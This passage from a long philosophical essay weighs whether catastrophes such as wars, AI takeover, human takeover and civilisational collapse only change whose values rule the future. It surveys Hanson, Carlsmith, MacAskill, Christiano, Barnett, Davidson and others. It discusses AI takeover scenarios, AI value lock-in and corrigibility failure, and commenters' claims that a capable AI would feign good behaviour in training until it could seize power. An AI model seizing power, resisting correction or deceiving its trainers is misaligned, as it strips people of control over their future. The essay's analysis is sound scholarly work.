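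If Garfinkel is right, we can't object to a catastrophe merely because it takes away control we would otherwise have kept. He suggests some more precise worries instead. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. In *The Matrix*, he notes, people may have almost as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but far less over their own lives. Future people might also be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time, which would be a loss only if the people who took control chose something better than what would otherwise have happened.

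A commenter on the post added that humanity can lose the potential for control even if it has never exercised control. That is a real loss, and the history of farming gives no reason to think we would suffer it even without a catastrophe.

Garfinkel also separates how free we are to choose an outcome from how bad the outcome is. He thinks AI could bring a future much worse by our values than farming was by the values of hunter-gatherers, because human biology strongly favours some values over others and AIs need not have the same biases. So even if nobody chose the great changes of the past, human nature may have limited how far they went, and it would not limit a change that replaces humans.

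He also doubts that drifting values caused most of the change in history. People did not take up farming because they had come to value hierarchy more. New technology changed how they lived, and this partly changed their values. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average human society in AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. If this is right, the values of the saved future depend heavily on which technologies people develop and how they use them, and it is a mistake to treat drift as a process that no one can affect.

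### Carlsmith's two replies

In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson accuses people of bias for fearing future AIs more than future humans. They do so because they think AIs are more likely to murder us, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. If AIs and future humans do not differ in these ways, the extra fear is only partiality towards our own group. Hanson's argument therefore depends on AIs turning out more like us than people expect, and future humans less like us.

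Carlsmith doubts that the facts support Hanson. Hanson expects companies to design AIs that fit into human jobs, and law and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain us. Carlsmith considers it hasty to infer from this that AIs will have values like ours, and he thinks the restraints may fail once AIs hold most of the hard power. He also suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by our values if they had time to reflect on them.

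His other reply grants Hanson's factual claims and supposes that human values would drift until our descendants cared only about making paperclips, a stock example of a worthless goal. Anyone who wants the future to be valuable should then try to gain more influence over how values change, because the drift also threatens the future's value. Similarly, if two rivers could flood a town, the town has reason to build a levee on each. The second river would be a reason not to build the first levee only if that river were sure to flood the town whatever anyone did.

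Hanson's natural answer is that we are glad the Greeks did not fix our values. But Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad of whatever gave them the values they have. Beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad we had left their values alone. It would be more informative to ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad they had not fixed ours. Aristotle might come to see that he was wrong to defend slavery and be relieved that he had not imposed it on us forever.

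Hanson can't easily use this example, because he doubts that reasoning has had much to do with how values change. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that values typically change when one faction wins a fight with another, and that the winners then explain why everyone should be happy with the result. He asks how far we can trust those explanations. If we can't trust them far, that is a reason to worry about ordinary drift, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less worrying.

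Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's unease about trying to control what later generations want, but he does not think it settles the matter. He argues that influencing which people come to exist is different from brainwashing people who already exist, and that we can steer away from worthless values while leaving room for moral progress.

### What "would have happened anyway" means

The idea becomes easier to test if we put a number on it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, estimate the long-run value of an event by multiplying three quantities:

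Change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is how much value the resulting state of affairs adds or removes per unit of time. Persistence is how long that state lasts. Contingency is the share of that time during which the state would not have existed without the event.

Suppose the war in the opening example brings in the victors' values, which make life worse by 3 units a year and last for 10,000 years, until humanity dies out. If these values would never have spread without the war, contingency is 100% and the war destroys 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 units. If they would have spread anyway, 500 years later, the war is responsible for only 500 of the 10,000 years, so contingency is 5% and the loss is 3 × 500 = 1,500 units.

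In practice we would not know which of these is true. Say there is a 60% chance that the values would have spread 500 years later and a 40% chance that they never would have. Expected contingency is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 100% = 43%, and the expected loss is 12,900 units. So a defender of the replacement claim must show more than that the values would probably have changed in the same way, because even a 60% chance of that leaves 43% of the loss.

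### Four conditions

Hanson's argument fully supports the replacement claim only if peacetime drift would lead to equally bad values at about the same time, with as much harm along the way, and nobody could slow or redirect it.

Even if peacetime values would have become very different from ours, they may also have been very different from the victors'. Suppose that life is worth 5 units a year under present values, 2 under the victors' values and 4 under the values that would have developed in peacetime. Preventing the war then gains 2 units a year, two-thirds of the 3 it would gain if present values lasted. But if peacetime would instead have led to a society worth only 1 unit a year, the war makes the long run better.

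Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* records a debate in which Hanson predicts that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. He thinks that as people have grown richer over the past few centuries, they have partly returned from farmers' values to foragers' values, becoming more promiscuous, more democratic and fonder of travel. If circumstances determine values, two societies in the same circumstances should end up with much the same values, whatever their history. But a catastrophe usually changes the circumstances, for instance by putting one group in charge of everyone else or by replacing humans with minds that have different needs.

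His opponent in the debate, Katja, distinguished harmless changes in values from changes she would not want. She enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to enjoy some other food, but she would not want to stop caring whether she likes what she eats. Much of the historical change in values may be of the harmless kind. If so, large changes in people's tastes and customs do not show that they would have given up what matters most to them.

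If the same change would have happened later anyway, the share of prevention's value that remains depends on how long humanity's future is. A 500-year delay preserves only 5% of that value in the example above, but it would preserve half if humanity had just 1,000 years left.

Two futures may reach the same values at the same time in different ways. In one, people change their minds after argument and experience, or their children quietly come to disagree with them. In the other, the victors kill or silence those who hold the old values. Ending up with the same values does not restore what the victims of the second process lost. The process also affects how confident we should be in the new values, because people who are free to object have some chance of noticing a mistake. Hanson's doubts about reasoning weaken this last point, but they would defeat it only if open argument never made any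 difference.

Hanson acknowledges part of the difference in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, where he says that one AI taking over suddenly would be less likely to respect the property rights of older humans than a whole world changing together. A commenter replied that he had left out the most obvious difference, that all humans die in the AI scenario.

Lastly, the argument requires that nobody can slow or steer the drift. Suppose peacetime values would otherwise become as bad as the victors' almost at once, but there is a 30% chance that people would find a way to keep them from getting worse. Preventing the war then has 30% of the value it would have without drift. Preventing the war and influencing the drift also make each other more valuable, because good values survive only if people avoid both the war and the drift towards worse values.

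Hanson thinks such efforts are dangerous. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, he discusses the "long reflection", in which humanity would delay irreversible decisions, perhaps for centuries, while it worked out what a good society would be. He thinks any central power strong enough to arrange this, or to limit competition between nations, could easily freeze values in place. MacAskill himself describes a "lock-in paradox", in which we would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

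This is a good objection to a world government with a mandate to supervise morality, but it has much less force against smaller measures. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, for example, that major international laws could lapse unless governments renewed them, and that governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space. Measures like these delay permanent decisions without giving anyone the power to make them alone.

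### Do the effects wash out?

All this assumes that the victors' values last, and they might not. Empires have fallen and official religions have changed, and many people infer that the effects of anything we do now, short of extinction, will eventually fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view "persistence skepticism". If it is true, the saved future and the post-catastrophe future become equally good in expectation after a while, and the replacement claim is right about everything after that. The war would still have harmed the people who lived before its effects faded.

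The view is awkward for people who worry mainly about AI. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another of MacAskill's essays, points out that AIs which disempowered or even killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation. We can call this bad in the long run only if we judge that their civilisation would be worse than ours. Someone who thinks it hopeless to predict the value of futures that contain a civilisation has no basis for that judgement, so they should accept the replacement claim about an AI takeover, apart from the harm to the people who live through it.

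MacAskill rejects the premise that effects eventually fade. History could be like a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still leaves the ball in one slot. Past upheavals happened partly because rulers died, failed to control what their successors believed, and faced rivals and unexpected inventions. He thinks several of these causes may soon disappear. He considers it reasonably likely that within our lifetimes we will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any intellectual task humans can. AGI could remove many of these limits on rulers.

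His clearest example is a permanent constitution. A government that dominates the world trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It puts the AGI in charge of the police and army, which consist of machines built to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. It also regularly loads the original copy to check whether the goals of the AGIs in use have changed.

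Values could also stay fixed without a constitution. A ruler who never aged would not need a successor, and a regime that could design its citizens could make them loyal, so it would not need to watch them. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever had the most power when people began to settle them would have a lasting advantage.

The first regime to take power also doesn't need to have these technologies already. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their rule for only ten years, but use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The war in the opening example could therefore have permanent effects even if the victors began with nothing more advanced than an ordinary secret police.

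Hanson's review gives three reasons to doubt that the values would stay fixed. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but it degrades as people modify it and the systems around it change. And any power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. The first two examples are good evidence that long life alone does not keep values stable. But the stored copy of the AGI would allow regular checks against the original values, roughly as if a firm could keep consulting its founder. Competition with aliens makes no practical difference here, because a billion years of bad government would matter even if it then ended.

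Lock-in can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the effects of the war would fade after 1,000 years and a 10% chance that they would last for a million. The effects would then last an expected 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,900 years, and over 99% of that comes from the less likely case. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as that of extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly by means other than extinction or AI takeover. These are personal judgements about technologies that do not yet exist. Even so, the replacement claim holds only if the chance of lock-in is extremely small, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that.

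An early lock-in also limits how far Hanson's peacetime drift can go. If values become fixed in fifty years, our descendants will not have a thousand years to drift away from us. The replacement claim would then hold only if the saved world locked in values as bad as the victors' within those fifty years. A peaceful world can lock in bad values too, but predicting that it will do so by then is much more specific than predicting that values will eventually change.

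### Would different societies converge?

The difference between two futures might also disappear if both societies keep improving until they are close to the best possible, as in one of the arguments for Dichotomy. The victors' values would then be temporary, and the replacement claim would be roughly true of the distant future because both futures would be excellent.

Societies might instead converge because competition favours one way of life, whether or not it is good. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, it is hard to believe that such forces would make a single kind of society inevitable. Future people will probably understand the forces that shape their culture and might agree to resist them.

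MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are also sceptical that people will converge on the best values. They compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is big and close, if the crew navigates well, or if the ship can send out several smaller boats. They argue that the island is small, because a society that seems wonderful to us might still waste most of its potential, and that future people are unlikely to find it.

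If a catastrophe leaves open debate intact, convergence in values would reduce the long-run difference it makes. But *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that dictators are less likely to reflect on their moral views because they don't have to defend them against critics. Moral progress may also depend on new generations who see things afresh, and a regime that designs its citizens could prevent this. Suppose free societies tend to reach good values and the victors' regime would not. The stronger that tendency is, the more the war destroys, because it prevents an excellent future that humanity would otherwise probably have had.

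## How good would a future ruled by other values be?

A war between governments leaves human beings in charge whichever side wins. In some other catastrophes, AI systems might take power from people, or a few people might use AI systems to take power from everyone else. The new rulers would probably go on to run a civilisation, so, as MacAskill says of AI takeovers, we have to judge whether it would be worse than ours. The fact that its rulers would have different values from ours is not enough to show that it would be.

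### What we need to know about the rulers

How good such a future would be depends on whether the new rulers are sentient, whether their lives go well if they are, and whether they pursue anything of value. All the rulers in this table have values very unlike ours.

| Rulers | Sentient? | Do they fare well? | Do they pursue anything of value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfeeling machines that make paperclips | No | Does not arise | No |
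| Machines that enjoy making paperclips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unfeeling machines that look after happy people | No | Does not arise | Yes |
| Miserable machines that look after happy people | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dictator who enjoys cruelty | Yes | Yes | No |

The example of machines that enjoy their work comes from Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). On the total view, their enjoyment counts in full, so a future with enough of them could be excellent even though paperclips are worthless. The answers for the dictator are the same as for those machines, but his future is dreadful because of what happens to his victims. We therefore have to ask how everyone in the future fares, including those without power.

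People easily confuse caring about a mind with approving of what it wants, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in his 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* If an AI can suffer, we should not mistreat it, but its capacity to suffer is no reason to be glad if it runs the universe. He thinks an AI's wants matter more for the long-run future than its feelings, because its wants would determine what happens to all the other stars and galaxies. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano responds to people who trust those wants because they think of AIs as our children, saying we could just as well compare AIs to the corporations we create. They might spread through space maximising something like PepsiCo's profits.

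The welfare of AIs matters even if nobody seizes power. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say that AI developers should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. If humans stayed in control but filled the world with sentient machines that hated their work, the future would be worth less, so preventing a takeover would have less value.

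### Successors we would choose

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should one day arrange our own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can have the Earth's resources. He assumes that we will be able to build minds with any morally relevant feature of ours, including consciousness, and that we can fairly easily leave out our vices and illnesses. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made life pleasant, so he sees no reason to think that human lives are close to the best possible.

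His moral premise is that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when we would have to give up comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist. Many people already accept a similar rule against harm. They think we should not warm the climate for a small gain to ourselves, even though the people who suffer most would never have been born under a different policy.

Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts the rule against harm should also accept the rule about benefits. Because our choices change who will be born, a ban on making the far future worse amounts to a ban on choosing the worse of two futures, which seems no different from a duty to choose the better one. Most large policies also do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we could adopt hardly any of them.

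Suppose the Earth can support either ten billion people with a welfare of 5 each or fifty billion artificial beings with a welfare of 9 each. The totals are 50 billion and 450 billion, so on the total view the artificial population is nine times as good. Under Shiller's proposal, each generation of humans could be smaller than the last, and the final one would live alongside its artificial descendants. Shiller does not want to kill anyone or stop people from having children.

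He considers several reasons for keeping humans. One is that struggle and imperfection give life depth. He answers that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could include whatever amount was best. Medicine might instead make humans healthier and kinder, but human bodies weren't designed for easy repair, and even perfect humans would need farmland. If humans add to the world's diversity, he says, a few small communities would be enough.

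We could also welcome artificial successors without letting them replace us. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die.

Shiller says sceptics can deny that we could make artificial minds or ever know that we had, claim that humans have some irreplaceable value, or claim that we owe future generations little. Even without these replies, his argument does not show that a takeover would be harmless. The successors he describes are good because people succeed in making them good. An AI takeover would probably mean that the designers had failed, and a human takeover would put people in charge whom nobody had selected for their virtues.

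### Successors we would get by accident

In his post on unaligned AIs, Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 90.

To show that some unaligned minds could pass this test, Christiano imagines simulating the Earth until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation. We would hand its members the real world only if we found that they would give a civilisation they had simulated the same chance. Their origins would be much like ours, and small differences, such as slightly smaller planets, seem unlikely to make their future much less valuable. Christiano calls this way of building an AI implausible. The thought experiment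 supports the claim that good successors are possible, but we can learn little from it about AIs that people would train to do useful work.

He gave a much lower estimate for the kind of unaligned AI we might actually build. If forced to guess, he said, he would expect its flourishing to recover 25% of the value we lose by failing to build an aligned one, though more thought might lower this to 0% or raise it above 90%. On the scale above, K is 100 and C is 25, so preventing the takeover saves 75, or three quarters of the value of the future. At 90%, it would still save 10. He guessed 25% despite being unusually open to the idea that AIs could be worthy successors.

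Christiano would also prefer an aligned AI to one that was only likely to be a good successor. If we keep control, we can think for longer and still hand over the world later, but once we hand it over, we probably can't take it back.

Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AI. He points out that on the total view it makes no difference whose preferences are satisfied, so getting AIs to share ours has no value in itself. Sharing our preferences would matter if it made future beings more likely to be conscious or happy, but he sees little reason to expect this. Many people think that octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. If so, consciousness has probably evolved more than once and may arise in many kinds of sophisticated mind. An AI's wish for a paperclip may seem arbitrary, but so does a person's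 wish for a luxury watch, and we still count the person's satisfaction at getting one.

He also doubts that humans would try to create as much wellbeing as possible. Few people hold the total view, and most would rather keep wild places wild than cover them with computers running happy minds. He expects people with obedient AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether those AIs were conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers were more efficient, as it would in a future run by AIs. A small population of very rich humans might have less total wellbeing than a huge population of poorer AIs.

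Barnett concludes that, on the total view, alignment may be roughly neutral. He still supports alignment work because it would be good for the people alive at the time, most of whom want to keep living. His argument therefore largely supports the replacement claim about the distant future, but it still implies that a takeover would harm those people.

### Does value come from aiming at it?

A commenter on Barnett's post objected, expecting most value to come from those who deliberately tried to create it and very little to arise as a side effect of economic production. Suppose people spend 1% of the world's resources on creating the best lives they can and 99% on other things, which produce 1 unit of wellbeing per unit of resources. If the 1% is 100 times as productive, it creates slightly more than half of all wellbeing. If it is 10,000 times as productive, it creates about 99%.

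The altruists could also buy a large share of the most useful resources. If most people compete for status, they may want land on Earth or the most impressive stars, which would become extremely expensive. The altruists might mainly want computing power to run minds with good lives, and could buy it cheaply from people who had little use for it. So even if we knew what fraction of people care about the total, we might not know what fraction of the possible value they would achieve.

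Barnett replied that happiness counts equally whatever the motive for creating it, so an AI that gave itself an intensely good experience for selfish reasons would add as much value as one that created the same experience in someone else. The commenter accepted that selfish happiness counts, but thought there would be far less of it, because selfish beings have no particular reason to create more beings. Ten billion humans looking after themselves, for example, would use the resources of space very inefficiently.

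But an unaligned AI might also aim to create good lives, and Barnett asked why humans should be more likely to do so. The commenter expected thoughtful humans to converge on similar views after long reflection, and expected present training methods to leave AIs with odd, specific values. Another commenter proposed a toy model with a million possible value systems built from human moral concepts. Humans hold a random sample that includes yours, and unaligned AIs hold another random sample. Every system in a sample has equal weight.

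Suppose each sample contains 1,000 systems and resources are divided equally among them. In the human future, your system is certain to get one thousandth of the resources. In the AI future, it has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so its expected share is one millionth. If every system except your own produces nothing you value, the human future is 1,000 times as good by your values. But if most of the million systems would create a future you thought fairly good, the two futures would be worth about the same.

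### Is value a narrow target?

The toy model is an extreme version of a view that many people who worry about AI hold. Yudkowsky argued that any future that doesn't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, his examples describe what happens if we forget to give a powerful AI one of our values. An AI without our dislike of boredom might repeat a single excellent experience forever, and one without a concern for consciousness might build a thriving civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

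*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Optimisation here means searching the available options for the one that scores highest. A head teacher who cares only about exam marks will usually do much of what a good teacher does, because in ordinary schools good teaching raises marks. With unlimited power, the same teacher could choose from vastly more ways of running a school, and the highest-scoring ones might consist of an exam with one trivial question, on which full marks would not be evidence that anyone had learned anything.

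In *An even deeper atheism*, another 2024 essay, Carlsmith says this argument is not airtight, because we also need to know when and why the connection between the two scores breaks down. He mentions Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular ways of being slightly different. Removing consciousness from our values is a small change to a description but a huge change to what it describes. Most small differences between real people are nothing like this.

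If value is fragile, a takeover by almost anyone would leave a nearly worthless future, so C is close to 0 and preventing a takeover seems extremely valuable. But Carlsmith asks whether the same reasoning implies that futures created by other humans would also be nearly worthless. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetitions of the best experience, or with perfect experiences inside a machine that cut people off from reality. Yudkowsky thinks such futures have lost nearly all their value. If the friends still wanted them after careful reflection, they would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky as an AI that wanted paperclips.

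Other moral disagreements also look small until someone takes them to extremes. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's observation that utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities mostly agree about everyday matters such as charity and theft, but recommend completely different things in extreme cases. A classical utilitarian wants as much bliss as possible, while a negative utilitarian might prefer that nothing existed. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure might each regard a universe full of the other's kind as wasted.

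We also can't assume that reflection would lead people to the same values. Yudkowsky thinks reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so an AI that thinks carefully about its values could end up with almost any values. His colleague Nate Soares adds that the first artificial minds will be messy collections of parts with no clear central goal. Carlsmith points out that human minds are messy too, and that this argument gives no reason to expect human values to stray less. Taken to its limit, the argument would lead you to distrust everyone else and then even the person you will be tomorrow, which is the "deeper atheism" of Carlsmith's title.

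Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But the conclusion would support a sweeping version of the replacement claim. If other humans' futures are as worthless to you as an AI's, preventing an AI takeover gains almost nothing unless you rule instead. Someone who argues from extreme fragility that a takeover would be disastrous therefore has to explain why the future without one wouldn't be worthless too.

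One explanation would be that people's values would converge on reflection, which Carlsmith regards as a strong and convenient hypothesis that has not yet been defended. Another is that people would run out of selfish uses for their wealth, as in one of the arguments for Dichotomy. But if this could happen to humans, perhaps designers could also give AIs wants that are easy to satisfy.

He finds it more helpful to think about the balance of power. Humans have never had identical values, and our institutions rely partly on nobody having absolute power to act on theirs. When power is shared, no one can push a single set of values to its extreme everywhere. Sharing power is not enough, though, because a world divided between staple-maximizing and thumbtack-maximizing machines would not be much better than one full of paperclips. Those with good values would also need enough power to protect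 themselves.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay used population growth to argue that the fear of other people's values can be misleading. Every new person reduces your relative power and wants something different from you, but hardly anyone thinks they would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. Other people can trade with us and invent things we need. The commenter thought powerful AIs might benefit us in the same way, unless they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

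Trade also makes shared power better than dictatorship by a randomly chosen person. Suppose 100 groups have equal shares of the future and each values only what it does with its own share. Each gets 1% of what it would get from ruling everything. If a random group became dictator instead, each would have a 1% chance of getting everything, which has the same expected value. But groups that share power can trade. If one wants land on Earth and another wants computing power, both can end up with more than 1% of what they want. Real dictators are not chosen at random, so the groups would not have equal chances of ruling.

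### Would a human dictator be worse than an AI?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson (2025) compares an AI takeover with one in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power. He first compares an average AI with an average human, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from bad behaviour that goes unnoticed. Developers can choose what they reward an AI for and watch it much more closely. They may still reward bad behaviour by accident, especially if an AI becomes clever enough to trick them into thinking its work is better than it is.

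The AIs or humans that seize power would not be average, so Davidson asks what we should expect of those that would. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of AI, whose rule would lead to futures worth 100, 90, 70 and −20, and four equally likely kinds of human, whose rule would lead to futures worth 70, 60, 50 and 20. The AIs average 60 and the humans 50. But if only those whose futures would be worth less than 30 are bad enough to seize power, an AI takeover is worth −20 and a human takeover 20. The AI takeover is worse, even though AIs are better on average, because we are less certain what AIs will value, and their values might be very bad.

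Davidson then says this picture is not quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their long-term goals are than on whether they respect law, property and other people's freedom. Whether an AI seizes power depends on its corrigibility, which means letting people correct it or shut it down. An AI takeover would show that training for corrigibility had failed, but developers might still have given the AI fairly good goals. In the example, if half of AI takeovers came from AIs with bad goals and half from AIs whose goals were no worse than average, an AI takeover would be worth 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 60 = 20, the same as a human takeover.

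People who seize power are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. A vengeful or sadistic ruler might cause suffering on purpose, which Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to do. But people often behave badly to get wealth or power, and a ruler who already had both would have less reason to. Davidson also thinks AIs would make fewer disastrous mistakes, for instance in dealing with threats, though a human who listened to AI advice might do just as well. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

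Much of this depends on his claim, in a January 2025 note, that the AI assistants of that time were kind, honest and cooperative. He expected later systems to learn mostly from automated tasks such as writing software, which reward them for being productive whether or not they are kind. He thought such AIs might waste large parts of the future, but still expected them to create a good deal of value. The earlier assistants' behavior in conversation is therefore limited evidence about what later AIs would do with power.

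Commenters on the LessWrong version of Davidson's note attacked the premise more directly. One argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever it wanted, because good behaviour earns rewards and keeps it safe until it can take over. We would then learn almost nothing about its goals from training. Another said that if an assistant reliably played a kind character in every relevant situation, it made little sense to insist that it was really something else. That is reasonable for situations we have seen, but they don't include an AI ruling the world.

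Several commenters thought the answer depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, an AI that seizes power probably has fairly good values, and Davidson may be right. If it is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything, and we would have expected that even before it took over. One commenter cited the many cases in which AIs trained by trial and error learned goals their trainers never intended, and another expected more such training. Davidson had argued that AIs would care about things humans can recognise, because both divide the world into similar concepts. But an AI can understand a concept without caring about what we care about. The commenter who cited the cases conceded that they were mostly evidence about whether AIs adopt the goals we intend, and weaker evidence that their goals would be alien to us.

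Commenters also disagreed about whether people would survive. One thought most human rulers would keep other people alive because they want love, admiration or fear from them. Another replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, while a ruler with advanced AI could replace everyone with machines that were better company. Some commenters thought humanity would be more likely to recover from a human takeover, because a human ruler might be easier to remove or might have a change of heart. Davidson answered that a dictator would ask AI for advice on how to stay in power. That would make recovery less likely, but even a small chance of it could be worth a lot, as in Greaves's example of the dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch.

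One commenter suggested that a dictator might leave most of the universe in decent hands, because most cruel people care about what happens around them and have no strong wishes about other galaxies. Another objected that many people have firm and ugly views about how everyone should live, and that a ruler obsessed with survival might convert every reachable star into stored energy.

Nobody in this exchange had a good way to measure the values of a future AI, and we have never seen a human with that much power. The comparison gives no strong reason to think either takeover would generally be better. Our estimates are therefore uncertain, but that doesn't mean the two futures are equally bad.

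### When a second takeover would cancel the gain

Suppose that an AI takeover would lead to a future worth A, a human takeover to one worth H, and a world in which many people share power to one worth G. If we prevent the AI takeover, there is a probability r that some humans seize power instead. Otherwise people share power. The saved future is then worth rH + (1 − r)G, and preventing the AI takeover gains:

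(1 − r)(G − A) − r(A − H)

If a human takeover is certain to follow, r is 1 and the gain is H − A. Prevention is then worthless in the long run only if human rule would be at least as bad as AI rule. If there is some chance of avoiding both, prevention is worthless only if human rule would be worse than AI rule by enough to outweigh that chance.

Suppose G is 100 and A is 20. If human rule would also be worth 20 and is 90% likely to follow, the saved future is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28, so prevention still gains 8. Prevention would gain nothing only if human rule were worth about 11, or −60 if human rule were 50% likely. So preventing the first takeover still has value when a second, equally bad one is likely but not certain. Even if the second were certain, prevention would preserve whatever value there was in the time between them.

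We should also use values of A and r that fit the action we are considering. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that alignment work makes the difference mainly when people only just succeed or only just fail. An AI that only just escaped human control might have kept more human values than a typical unaligned one, in which case A would be higher and preventing its takeover would gain less.

How we prevent an AI takeover can also change the chance of a human one. Making AIs perfectly obedient without limiting who can command them might stop them from seizing power but help a would-be dictator do so. In that case r rises, and prevention may do harm if human rule would be worse than AI rule. Other measures reduce both dangers. Another commenter recommended better security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that people who want to seize power cannot steal them, and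 thought this would also make an AI takeover less likely.

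## Would a society rebuilt after a collapse be worse?

After a nuclear war or a pandemic that wrecked civilisation without ending it, humans would still be in charge. If they rebuilt, they might eventually have the same technology we would have had, and the only lasting difference might be what they valued and how they governed themselves. The idea that a catastrophe only changes whose values rule is most literally true in this case. The long-run benefit of preventing the collapse depends on how likely the survivors are to rebuild and how their society would compare with the one we would otherwise have had.

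### Would the survivors rebuild?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. A society might stay poor for centuries and still recover, and it might do so without bringing back today's institutions.

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) describe several paths the survivors might take. They might keep farming but lose industry, or lose both and live by hunting and gathering. From either state they might recover, remain there, or die out in a later disaster. Baum and colleagues think farming would likely survive or return, because people would remember it and would still have crops that earlier farmers spent thousands of years improving.

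Its estimate for industry is much lower, at about even odds that survivors who lost industry would ever regain it. Industry has developed only once, in Britain, and then spread. China, Greece, India and Rome all had advanced farming societies with large trading networks, but none industrialised first. Survivors would also lack the most accessible coal, oil and metal ores, which we have already used. But they could use water power, take processed metal from the ruins of cities, and see from those ruins that industry was possible.

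Others are more confident that civilization would recover. Robin Hanson thinks that once survivors could share innovations and grow as fast as our farming ancestors did, they would regain our population and productivity within 20,000 years. If humanity has a million years left, even a 20,000-year delay would take up 2% of that time. In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a summary of MacAskill's discussion of collapse, Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on the subject, also says unrecoverable collapse is unlikely.

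### Beckstead's argument

Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, argued in 2015 that catastrophes short of extinction may threaten the long-run future about as much as extinction does, if there is some chance that civilisation would never fully recover from them. This is because he thinks events that kill hundreds of millions of people are much more likely than events that kill everyone, with the possible exception of advanced AI. His post on GiveWell's blog, *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, argued against the view, held by some people who care about the distant future, that only extinction matters much because humanity would recover from anything less.

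He starts with how unusual the last few centuries have been. Science and wealth grew faster than ever before, while democracy and religious tolerance spread and slavery declined. Nobody fully understands why. The historian David Christian told him that industrialisation in some very general form was close to inevitable once a species could pass on enough knowledge. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe.

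Past disasters give us little reason to be confident that a rebuilt society would be as good as the one before it. The world wars and the 1918 flu each killed around 5% of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the modern period of rapid progress and so could not have interrupted it. Beckstead compares us to someone with almost no experience of trees who is looking after a sapling. If the sapling survives losing 40% of its branches, that person still can't be confident that it will grow into a great redwood.

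A collapse might, for instance, stop scientific progress. Researchers learn much of their craft by working with each other, and they are concentrated in fairly few places. If the catastrophe struck those places hardest, progress might stall for decades or never resume. During a long stall, another disaster could kill the survivors, or people could burn the remaining fossil fuels before finding a substitute. An authoritarian regime might also take power and later use advanced technology to keep it forever.

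Social progress could fail too. Open societies might lose power to authoritarian ones, or a less tolerant culture might come to dominate the world. If wars between states became common again while weapons kept improving, a later war could cause extinction. Beckstead also worries about who would make irreversible decisions. He would rather have superintelligent AI built by capable scientists in open societies than by less careful ones working for a dictator in a violent world.

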